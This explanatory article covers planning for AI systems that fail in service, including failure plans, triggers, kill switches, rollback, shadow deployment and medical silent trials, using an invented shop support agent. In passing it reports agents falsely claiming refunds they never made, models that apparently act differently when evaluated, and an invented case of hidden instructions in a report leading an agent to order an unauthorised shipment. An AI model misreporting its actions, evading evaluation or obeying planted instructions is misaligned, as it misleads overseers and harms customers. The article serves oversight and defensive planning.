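# Planning for AI systems that fail in use: shadow deployment, staged rollout, drift monitoring, near-miss reporting and incident drills

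## What it means to plan for an AI system failing in use

Organisations test AI systems before putting them into service, but tests miss some failures. Planning for failure in use means deciding, before release, how the organisation will notice such a failure, limit the damage, fix what went wrong and learn from it. Most of the practices are older than modern AI. Engineers try a new version on real inputs before anyone depends on its answers. They release it to a few users before the rest, monitor it for changes, collect reports of harm and near misses, and rehearse how they will respond when it fails.

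In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-support agent, a program that uses a large language model (a model trained on a large amount of text to produce answers in ordinary language) and can also act through other software. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds. If the agent makes a mistake in one conversation in a thousand, 100 conversations go wrong each day, and some of those involve refunds.

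### The parts of a deployed system

Besides the model, the agent includes a prompt (standing instructions that the shop's staff wrote, including the refund policy), settings such as how long the model may reason before answering, tools such as the order lookup and the refund function, data feeds such as prices and delivery records, and the serving software that carries messages between these parts. "Deployed system" means the whole agent. A team that thinks only of the model will test carefully when it replaces the model but approve a prompt edit without similar care.

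Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran into this in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits had made the interface look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
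- On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software would clear the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and coding quality fell. The line came out four days later.

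The API, which gives outside developers direct access to the company's models, was unaffected throughout. This is good evidence that the problem was in the systems around the models.

A data feed can do the same. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for other firms' websites, published an account of its outage of 18 November 2025. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request that it bases the score on, and a database query rebuilds that file every five minutes. Engineers changed the permissions on the database, a couple of steps away from the model. Because the query did not specify which database to read, it then began to return duplicate rows, and a file that normally held about 60 features grew past the software's limit of 200.

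In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) sorted high-severity incidents in Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024 by cause. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use of the service for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. None of these categories covers the model itself. Part of the reason must be that Microsoft was looking at these incidents as a host, whose main job is to keep models running, and 45.9% of the services were still in development or preview. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how a shop's support agent will fail, but they suggest that a configuration change deserves at least as much care as a new model.

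The comparison that matters before a release is between two whole systems, the incumbent (the version now in use) and the candidate (the proposed replacement), even if they differ by a single line of prompt. A system can also change without a release. If a courier firm alters the format of its delivery records, a shop that uses those records has a different system, even though nobody at the shop decided to change it.

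### Silent failure

When ordinary software fails, for example because it cannot read a file, it often stops and returns an error, which sets off an error-counting alarm. Machine-learning systems tend to keep producing output in the usual format but with the wrong content. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a focus-group study of people who look after such systems, describes this as failing silently, through wrong decisions instead of crashes.

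The Cloudflare outage included both kinds of failure, because the company was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The new version crashed on the oversized file, and visitors got error pages. An automated test detected the problem within about three minutes of the first errors. The old version showed no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used that score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. The crash did more damage that day, so silent failures are not always worse, but they are harder to find.

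Language models make this harder because their wrong output is fluent. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund of $686, but the database has no record of one. For the shop, this is close to the worst ordinary case, because the transcript reads well, no software raises an error, and the customer leaves content and comes back angry a fortnight later. The study also tested agents on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps that are scored by the state of the database, regardless of what the agent claims. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, these false successes made up 75.8% of failures. Using a second language model to read the record and judge whether the agent had succeeded barely helped there, with an AUROC of 0.54 at best, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These benchmark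 results give no rate for live systems, but they are a strong reason to check the refund ledger instead of the transcript.

The error can also start upstream of the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines tools that return a well-formed reply with the web's standard success code but a wrong number inside. When agents were warned, their stated confidence dropped and many mentioned the warning, but they tended to give a number anyway, and 70.1% of their answers were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%. When the software around the model withheld the suspect value, 1.7% of answers were wrong, but the agent left more questions unanswered, which some organizations may not accept.

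*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for the general pattern in which an error from another component enters the model's input text and the model turns it into reasonable-sounding prose. The paper draws on 22 documented incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system. The failures that went undiscovered longest occurred where components meet, for instance between the stored code and the copy in use. Evidence from one system cannot show how common this is, though the mechanism looks general.

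AI systems can fail without raising an error, which leaves more of the detection to people. Chen and colleagues found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, the service returned invalid output without raising an error. Immature monitoring explains some of the gap between the two reporting rates, since many teams had adapted monitors built for other kinds of service.

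### Why offline evaluation cannot settle the matter

Offline evaluation tests a system on a fixed set of inputs before release, without involving live users. It is cheap and catches many problems, so it is worth doing, but passing it leaves several questions open.

Test inputs may not resemble real ones. Before adding a line about shorter answers, Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. The later investigation used a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A caching bug was even harder to catch because it appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle for over an hour, which a test that runs without a pause never produces.

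A test set can also miss a flaw because it is too small. Suppose the shop has 500 test conversations, perfectly representative of real ones, and its AI system has a flaw that affects one conversation in a thousand. The chance that the flaw appears in none of the 500 is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. The shop would need roughly 3,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In use, the same flaw would appear about 100 times on the first day.

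*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adds that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so passing a case once does not guarantee passing it again. It also cites findings that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests than in service. Users also do things that no test author thought of. The shop's customers will paste in a courier's email and ask the agent to settle the dispute, or switch language halfway through a complaint.

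Other effects appear only once people react to the system. Customers may learn which story gets a refund and pass it on. Staff who see weeks of good answers may stop checking. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the second problem "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is warranted. It seems plain that no fixed set of inputs could reveal this gap. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, and how fast the gap grows in a real workplace is an open question.

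Live use doesn't give clear evidence of how well a system works either. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that offline improvements were hard to see in business figures, because the effects are small and both the system and the world around it keep changing. A system's actions can also hide the evidence. If the support agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop never learns whether the claim was honest.

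### The defences, in order

Since no single check covers all of this, organisations use several, in roughly the order in which a new version meets them:

1. Write a failure plan before release, covering what counts as failure, who acts, and how to withdraw the system.
2. Test the candidate on real inputs while users still see only the incumbent's answers.
3. Release in stages, to a small share of users first and to more as the candidate meets stated conditions.
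4. Monitor for drift, which is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the system's behaviour.
5. Collect reports of incidents, in which the system caused harm or broke a stated limit, and of near misses, which could have become incidents but did no harm, through luck or because someone stopped them.
6. Hold drills, so that the people in the plan have worked through a failure before a real one arrives.

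Testing on live traffic, staged release and monitoring come from software operations. Rao and colleagues write that practice in that field was coming together by 2008 around "DevOps", which builds monitoring into development, and that a machine-learning counterpart, "MLOps", followed later. Near-miss reporting comes from aviation, where crews and controllers report events that nearly became accidents. Drills come from emergency planning, in which fire services, hospitals and local authorities rehearse disasters together. Computer security supplied the framework for responding once something has gone wrong.

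These practices are better established for ordinary software than for AI. Drawing on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues say that best practice for monitoring deployed AI is still at an early stage. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance that does not yet exist.

### The incident-response cycle

The security framework is a cycle of preparing, detecting, containing, recovering and learning. The standard American version comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2012 handbook divided the cycle into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed improvements back into preparation.

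*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that handbook in April 2025 and dropped the circular model. It explains that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to share its lessons waits too long. The new model has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect form a base of everyday risk management that also serves as preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Continuous improvement runs between these two levels, drawing lessons from every function at any time and sending them to whoever can use them. NIST lets organisations use whichever model suits them, so the five plain words are still usable,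 provided that learning happens throughout.

NIST wrote this for security, and every example of an incident in its introduction involves an attacker. The shop's agent can pay out the wrong refunds without an attacker, but the steps still apply. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) already builds a version of them into the working loop of AI agents.

Suppose a change in the courier's feed makes delivered parcels look lost, and the agent starts refunding customers who have their goods. The shop prepared for this months earlier by deciding who may switch off the refund tool and making sure it kept a log of every refund with the data behind it. An alarm on refunds per hour might detect the problem, or a warehouse clerk might notice that the numbers look odd. To contain the damage, the person on duty switches off the refund tool and leaves the agent answering questions. Rollback, meaning a return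 to an earlier version of the agent, would not help, because the earlier version reads the same feed. (In Chen and colleagues' sample, engineers resolved only 15.2% of the high-severity incidents by rolling something back.) Recovery means repairing the feed, turning refunds on again, and going through the log to decide which payments to reclaim and which to write off. To learn from the failure, the shop adds a check on the feed and, the same afternoon, tells the team that runs the stock-ordering system, which also reads the courier's data.

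## Writing the failure plan: triggers, owners and ways to withdraw a system

In the courier fault, the person on duty could switch off refunds at once because someone had built the switch and told her she could use it. A failure plan records decisions like these. For each way the system can fail, it lists a measurable trigger, a person authorised to act, a first action, a fallback for users and a time limit.

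The first action in a failure plan has to work before anyone knows the cause. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents guidance from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US security agencies. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers those weeks. One test, from Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, is whether staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whatever the cause.

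Suppose a fault makes the shop's system issue a wrong refund of $40 in one conversation out of fifty. At an average of 4,167 conversations an hour, that is about 83 wrong refunds, or $3,300, every hour. If staff contain the fault in 15 minutes, the shop loses about $830. If nobody acts during an eight-hour night, it loses almost $27,000. Staff need time to notice the fault, decide what to do and act, and a plan mainly shortens the time spent deciding.

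### An early framework, and why companies hesitate

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how to withdraw all or part of an AI model from use. It is for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. Its proposed corrections range from blocking one user to destroying the model. These work only if the developer controls access, because a company cannot recall a model that anyone can download.

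Their process adapts NIST's 2012 handbook and has four stages:

1. Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns authority and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. Monitoring and analysis: staff gather data, separate real incidents from false alarms and pass serious ones up.
3. Execution: the developer restricts the model, alerts the authorities and moves customers to their fallbacks.
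4. Recovery and follow-up: the developer repairs and retests the model, decides whether it should return at all, and looks for what the earlier checks missed.

The paper also explains why a company might have such a plan and not use it. Pulling a model breaks customers' products, which costs the developer money, damages its reputation and may breach contracts that promise a minimum uptime. Less careful competitors can pick up the customers who leave. Withdrawal may also achieve little if freely downloadable models soon match the withdrawn one. Competition also tempts developers to release early and rely on fixing problems later. O'Brien and her co-authors suggest remedies including contracts that permit withdrawal, credits for affected customers and shared industry commitments. Their three worked cases are invented, so the paper shows how a withdrawal might go but not how often these pressures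 have prevented one.

Later guidance adds named roles, time limits and steps for particular kinds of system. Practitioners evidently think there is more to write. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank work on AI security. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but their disclosed interests mainly concern testing, auditing and agent oversight.

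### Listing the failures and ranking them

A team can build the list by asking what each part of the deployed system would do if it went wrong. Starting from attackers is a mistake. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which were unintentional. Those cases predate today's agents, and attacks may be less likely to reach the press, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Much of the newer guidance comes from security bodies, and a team that copies their lists may have entries for stolen models and poisoned training data but none for a courier that changes a file format.

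Each failure then needs a severity level. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions and takes the highest score as the overall severity. An incident that scores 2 for lost function and 4 for exposed data is therefore critical, whereas an average would have rated it lower. China's official guidelines for generative AI also use four levels, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

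Scoring an incident takes some judgement about context. Microsoft treats wrong medical information as more serious than a wrong trivia answer, even if the model made the same kind of error. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also suggests asking whether the incident is still going on and whether the agent has broad permissions, which helps staff guess how much worse things will get.

Reversibility matters as much as severity. The shop can reclaim a wrong refund or write it off, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has read it. A failure that nobody can undo needs a lower trigger threshold and a more drastic response, even if it is rare. It also helps to trace where the wrong output goes. OWASP includes the decisions that bad output has already influenced, and the other systems that use it, in an incident's "blast radius".

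### Setting triggers

A numeric trigger is better than "unusual refund activity" because the night shift would have to argue about what counts as unusual. Choosing the number takes some arithmetic.

Suppose the agent normally issues 125 refunds an hour by day and 20 an hour at night, and the alarm sounds at one and a half times the usual figure. If refunds arrive independently, the daytime count typically varies by about 11 either way (the square root of 125), so chance will almost never raise it to 188. At night, chance alone produces 30 or more refunds in about 2% of hours, or roughly one false alarm every six nights. Real refunds come in clumps, for instance after a late delivery van, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. The shop could set a higher multiple at night or count over a longer period.

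The fault that causes 83 wrong refunds an hour would trip this alarm on an ordinary day, but a fault in one conversation in a thousand would not, because it adds only about four an hour. To find the smaller fault, the shop has to check individual refunds against delivery records, and it needs a separate trigger for the wrong refunds this check finds.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that staff will learn to ignore alarms if too many are false. They suggest low thresholds for gentle responses and high ones for drastic responses. They would also automate the response where a person would be too slow, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The shop can do this simply by having the refund function refuse to pay more than 250 refunds in an hour, which limits the loss even if everyone is asleep. Staff also need to be able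 to act when no threshold has been crossed, since some failures won't have been listed.

### Who may stop the system without asking

The guides differ on who decides to withdraw a system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer carries it out and legal staff advise. OWASP gives the decision on rollback or a kill switch to a "model governance lead". Either arrangement could work, but if a company adopted both guides without noticing the difference, each of these two people could wait for the other to act.

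A more practical question is who can shut a system down alone when senior staff are unavailable. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts misbehaving overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further authorisation. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line call a halt, but they leave open how an AI company should divide this authority.

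The argument for letting many people stop a system is that a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a late one. Microsoft makes the same argument about raising the alarm, and says that companies should expect early warnings and not penalise them. At the shop, half an hour without automatic refunds delays only about 60 payments, so any support employee should be able to turn them off. Turning away every customer does more harm, and in a hospital or a power company a sudden stop could itself be dangerous, so who has authority to act should depend on the action. Restarting is rarely urgent, so there is usually time to get a second person's agreement, which protects against a tired engineer restarting too soon because they want the incident to be over.

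### The range of withdrawals

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities, limits on uses, and shutdown. A company that runs an agent on someone else's model has a similar range of options, from editing a sentence in the agent's instructions to shutting the agent down.

Changing the prompt takes minutes and costs almost nothing. For example, the shop might tell the agent to stop discussing warranties. But the model may not always follow the instruction, and an edit written in a hurry is an untested release. Anthropic's line about shorter answers shows how much effect one sentence can have. Restoring the previous prompt is safer than writing a new one, and the plan can also include a few edits that the team has already tested.

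Removing a tool takes seconds if a switch exists, and it works whatever the model writes, because other software enforces it. The shop's staff would then have to handle about 2,160 refunds a day, which would take 22 people doing 100 each. The agent may also go on promising refunds if its prompt still lists them as something it can issue, so the switch should change the prompt too. For other designs, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests similar steps, such as resetting the memory of an assistant that remembers past conversations, or quarantining the source from which a system retrieves documents.

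Limiting users or volume also takes minutes. If the agent handles only a tenth of conversations, the 83 wrong refunds an hour fall to about eight, and engineers can still watch the fault happen. But customers who reach the agent face the same risk as before, and the rest have to wait. Blocking particular users helps if they are abusing the system, but not if the cause is a broken feed.

Rollback can take minutes for a small system and much longer for a large one; OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT fully to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025. Rollback also removes whatever the new version had fixed, and it helps only if the release caused the failure. *Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon Web Services, distinguishes rollback from "fallback", in which a simple rule replaces the model, and from "roll through", in which the team promotes the next version. Rolling through can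 deliver a fix that the next version already contains, but that version has usually had the least testing of any.

Shutdown stops everything quickly, but it would leave the shop with 100,000 unanswered conversations a day. If one employee can handle 60 a day, replacing the agent would take about 1,670 people, so handing over to staff isn't a workable fallback for the whole service. The shop would need a web form for most requests and a phone line for urgent ones.

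These numbers are a good reason to build small switches early. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Japanese government's AI safety institute (Japan AISI), argues that operators who cannot tell which part is failing, or cannot isolate it, end up shutting down the whole system. It recommends designs that let them stop a single module or outside connection. This advice fits the shop well, except when staff can't tell how far a data leak extends. In that case, shutting everything down is the sensible choice.

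### What makes rollback hard

Teams often treat rollback as an undo button. It restores old software, but the world has moved on in the meantime.

Stored state, the information a system saves for later use, can cause problems in a rollback. Suppose the new agent marks approved refunds in a field that the old agent never reads. After a rollback, the old agent treats a refunded request as unpaid and pays it again. The team can avoid this by keeping stored data readable by both versions until it is sure it won't need to roll back. It should also list the actions that are unfinished at the moment of the switch, because a rollback does not reverse payments already sent.

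Other products may depend on the new version. O'Brien and colleagues note that even reducing the length of text a model accepts will break any product that sends longer text. They add that Microsoft pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either. Companies will find it harder to withdraw a model that has been in service for a year. The plan should list the systems that read the agent's output and a person to call for each.

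The older version may also be gone, because the team deleted it or the supplier retired the model it ran on. Sometimes it still runs but quotes last year's returns policy. Keeping the previous version ready for a fixed period after a release adds hosting costs, and someone has to keep its policy text and connections up to date. If the older version might have the same fault, going back to it may not help, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to withdraw both.

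Dependence on a supplier makes these problems worse, because the shop can restore its own prompt and tools but only the supplier can restore the model. The Coalition for Secure AI makes model providers responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and infrastructure, and customers responsible for prompts, filtering and incident detection. The shop would therefore have to notice a bad model update itself and then wait for the supplier to fix it.

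Japan AISI describes an invented dispute of this kind. Hidden instructions in a report lead a company's planning agent to order an unauthorised shipment at night. The developer insists the model is normal, the provider calls the command unexpected, and the company doesn't have the records to establish what happened. Better logs would help the customer whatever the terms of the contract. Before signing, the shop should also ask for a fixed model version, notice before the supplier retires it and a contact who answers at night. It can test a second supplier's model in advance, but that model will have its own failures and needs the same checks as any other candidate.

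The supplier may also withdraw the model for its own reasons. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to reserve that right in their contracts and to require customers to keep fallbacks. This is reasonable for safety, but the shop must then plan for losing the model with little or no warning.

Finally, people get used to the new version. Customers who have had refunds in a minute will resent waiting three days, and managers may have moved the staff who used to process refunds. Telling customers at launch that instant refunds are on trial would soften the complaints. Keeping the old refund route open also helps, so that some staff still know how to use it. Because people become more attached to a release over time, a team with doubts about it has good reason to withdraw it early.

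### Testing the fallback

A fallback can fail for a simple reason, such as a night manager's account lacking permission to activate it. The team should try each withdrawal on a test copy first, measure the time from decision to effect, and then try it on a small share of live traffic at a quiet hour. It should check what happens to refunds in progress, whether requests reach the staff queue, and whether the service comes back properly afterwards, and it should rehearse people's decisions in a separate exercise.

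The switch that stops the agent should not depend on the agent, because an agent that can ignore a refund policy can also ignore a message asking it to stop. Japan AISI recommends a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that keeps working when the system misbehaves.

Restoring service needs care because one good answer is weak evidence that a system whose answers vary has been fixed. Microsoft divides the repair into three stages: containment in the first hour, broader measures over the next day, and a fix at the source over days or weeks. Each stage has criteria for starting and finishing, and is followed by a watch period in which staff test the system under varied conditions.

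### One page for the support agent

The shop's plan might look like this. The time limit runs from the trigger to the completed first action.

| Failure and severity | Trigger | Who may act alone | First action and fallback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shows one customer another's data (4, irreversible) | One confirmed case | Any support employee | Shut down the agent; open the web form and urgent phone line | 15 minutes |
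| Agent pays wrong refunds (3, partly recoverable) | Refunds reach 1.5 times the usual hourly figure by day, or twice at night; software blocks payments above 250 an hour | Any support employee | Switch off the refund tool and change the prompt; staff process refunds | 15 minutes |
| Agent announces refunds that it never made (3, recoverable if found early) | Five promises in an hour with no matching entry in the ledger | Payments manager | Send refund conversations to staff; issue confirmations only from the ledger | 1 hour |
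| Agent misstates the returns policy (2, recoverable) | Three wrong answers in a daily sample of 200 | Engineer on call | Restore the previous prompt and link to the written policy | 1 hour |
| Supplier's model fails or changes (2, recoverable) | 5% of requests fail for five minutes, or more than five of 50 fixed test questions go wrong | Engineer on call | Use the second supplier's model without the refund tool; if that fails, open the web form | 30 minutes |

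All the numbers are invented, and a real shop would set them from its own records. On about three days in four, the policy trigger would catch an error that affects 2% of conversations, but it would usually miss a much rarer one. Even a misstated policy can be expensive. OWASP recounts that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

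The 15-minute limits follow OWASP's example for a critical incident, which also allows four hours to remove the cause and eight to restore service. Staff can promise to throw a switch in 15 minutes, but the shop sets no deadline for finding the cause because understanding a fault may take longer than four hours, or even weeks if Brennen is right.

The bottom of the page lists a deputy for each named person, the two people who must agree to a restart, and the date of the next review. It also includes an instruction about preserving evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the affected data copied before containment, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm ahead of investigation. The shop can mostly avoid this conflict by continuously recording prompts, raw outputs, tool calls and the data behind each refund, so that the person on duty doesn't have to save anything before pressing the switch.

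## Testing a new version on real traffic before users see it

The shop already records every prompt, tool call and refund so that staff can investigate incidents. It can also use these records, along with live traffic, to see how a new version handles real requests before any customer depends on it. In a shadow deployment, the new version runs on copies of live requests, and the team records its outputs but never uses them to serve customers. In a replay, the new version answers stored requests. Both methods work less well for an agent that takes several steps and changes things as it goes, so the team may have to simulate the customers and the tools.

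### Running a shadow deployment

Suppose the shop wants to move its support agent to a newer model. A shadow deployment takes six steps:

1. Copy the request. Software in front of the agent sends each conversation to the incumbent as usual and sends a copy of some of them to the candidate. The copy must include everything the incumbent had, such as earlier messages and the order record, because a parcel that was in transit at noon may be at the customer's door by one o'clock.
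2. Run both versions. The incumbent answers the customer without waiting for the candidate. The candidate needs its own quota with the model supplier and the courier, or the test could slow down the live service.
3. Block every side effect. The candidate may read data but not change it. In place of the refund function, the email sender and anything that edits an order, the team installs recorders that store the attempted call and do nothing else.
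4. Log both results, with the tool calls, the time taken, the cost and the exact version of every part.
5. Compare the results, starting with what each version tried to do.
6. Decide, using conditions that the team wrote down before the test. A candidate that passes goes on to a canary, a small share of real users.

Blocking side effects is the step that can hurt customers if it goes wrong. The block has to cover payments and emails, but also actions that are easier to overlook, such as closing a support ticket, saving a note to the agent's memory or adding to the refund count that sets off the alarm. It has to sit outside the candidate, because forbidding refunds in the prompt would change the system being tested. A simple check is to give the candidate a refund request from an invented customer who clearly qualifies, then confirm in the payments ledger that no money moved.

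Before comparing the new version with the current one, the team can run a second copy of the current version in the new one's place. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so two identical agents may make different refund decisions in, say, 3% of conversations. If the new version then differs from the current one in 4%, most of that difference is ordinary variation. If the two identical copies differ in 15%, the shadow set-up probably has a fault, such as a missing data feed.

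Two versions of a chat agent almost never produce the same wording, so counting textual differences is useless. The team can first compare actions, such as whether each version tried to issue a refund, for how much, and on which order. Judging the wording requires human graders or a second model, and both make errors.

### A paired comparison

Suppose the agent starts each conversation with a yes-or-no classifier that decides whether the customer is asking for a refund. The shop runs a candidate classifier in shadow on 10,000 conversations drawn at random from a week of traffic. The current and candidate versions give different answers on 400 of them.

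Staff need to label only the 400 conversations where the two versions disagree. When two yes-or-no answers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy between the versions. Someone reads each conversation, without knowing which version gave which answer, and decides what the customer wanted. At a minute each, this takes less than seven hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 10,000.

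The candidate is right on 230 conversations and the incumbent on 170, so the candidate gets 60 more right out of 10,000, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, gives the odds that this is luck. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The expected split would be 200 to 200, with a standard deviation of 10 (half the square root of 400), so the candidate's 230 is three standard deviations above it. The test statistic is the square of that figure:

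(230 − 170)² ÷ (230 + 170) = 3,600 ÷ 400 = 9.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 9.0 or more about 0.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points.

Pairing makes it possible to detect such a small gain. If the shop gave each version its own 10,000 customers, and the current version was right 90% of the time, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.42 points, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be luck. With pairing, the standard error is 0.2 points, because both versions are run on the same easy and hard cases.

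The result does not measure either version's accuracy, since both could be wrong on many of the 9,600 conversations where they agree. Labelling a random 200 of those would give a rough estimate. The test also assumes the cases are independent, so a customer who wrote in five times about one parcel should count only once.

McNemar's test treats all errors as equal, but some may matter more to the shop than others. A wrong "yes" offers a refund to someone who only wanted a delivery date, while a wrong "no" keeps an angry customer from getting help. Staff should read the 170 conversations that the candidate got wrong and the incumbent got right. If most of them are in Portuguese, the candidate is worse for Portuguese speakers even though it is better on average.

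Sometimes the candidate is cheaper and only needs to be about as good as the current version. Suppose the split had been 215 to 185. The statistic would be 2.25, too small to show an improvement, but the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7 points. A team that had decided beforehand to accept a loss of 0.2 points could go ahead, because the interval excludes a loss that large.

### Cost, privacy and missing answers

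Running the candidate on every conversation roughly doubles the model bill, and running it on a tenth of them adds about 10%. A tenth is plenty to catch common errors but can miss rare ones.

A shadow deployment also creates a second store of customers' names, addresses and complaints. If the candidate runs on another company's model, it sends that data to a firm the customers may never have heard of. The shop can strip out card numbers and delete the logs after a month, but it must leave in addresses because an agent needs them to trace parcels. Hospitals face stricter rules. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the review board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device.

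*Transforming sepsis management* points to a problem for informed consent when a silent model may produce findings that doctors could have acted on but were not meant to see. The shop has a milder version of this problem. If the candidate flags a stolen account that the incumbent missed, staff should protect the customer and drop the case from the comparison. It is better to write that rule before the test starts.

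It can take a long time to learn the outcome needed to score a prediction. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently for six months in 2024 at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers could score each prediction once the child's stay was over. The model in *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* runs silently each morning at Amsterdam UMC and estimates the chance that an outpatient will die or have an unplanned hospital admission within two years, so nobody can fully score its predictions until the two years are up.

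*AI as an intervention* suggests shortening the wait in silent trials by measuring an earlier outcome that tends to correlate with the final one. The shop might use a courier's scan within three days as a stand-in for the final settlement of a lost-parcel claim. A stand-in can mislead, for example if couriers scan parcels that they then leave at the wrong house.

A shadow test can't measure how the candidate affects users, because users never see its answers. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp, and the incumbent asks for a photo where the candidate would have offered a replacement. The customer sends a photo, and the rest of the conversation follows from the incumbent's request. The team can still compare the two versions fairly one reply at a time, by giving the candidate the real conversation up to each reply, but it can't learn how the conversation would have ended if the candidate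 had been answering.

### What silent trials in medicine found

Medicine has some of the most detailed published accounts of shadow deployment, under the name "silent trial". *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a silent trial adds to a test on old records from other hospitals by showing whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether different data go missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. Only a study in which clinicians see the output can show that patients benefit.

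Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* on a model their team built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the team ran it on new patients without showing its predictions to the treating clinicians. On these patients' 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

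The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, and the balance of left and right kidneys was different. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The researchers then found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and that the two formats looked different after the same preparation steps. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.85.

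The 0.85 may overstate the model's performance, because the researchers had found their fix by experimenting with those patients' data. So they retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. The model still raised a false alarm on nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, which the team accepted in order to miss very few obstructions.

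A random split of the old data could not have revealed the fault, because the training and test images came from the same set of files. A test at another hospital might also have missed it if that hospital stored JPEGs. This supports the argument in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) for evaluating medical AI locally.

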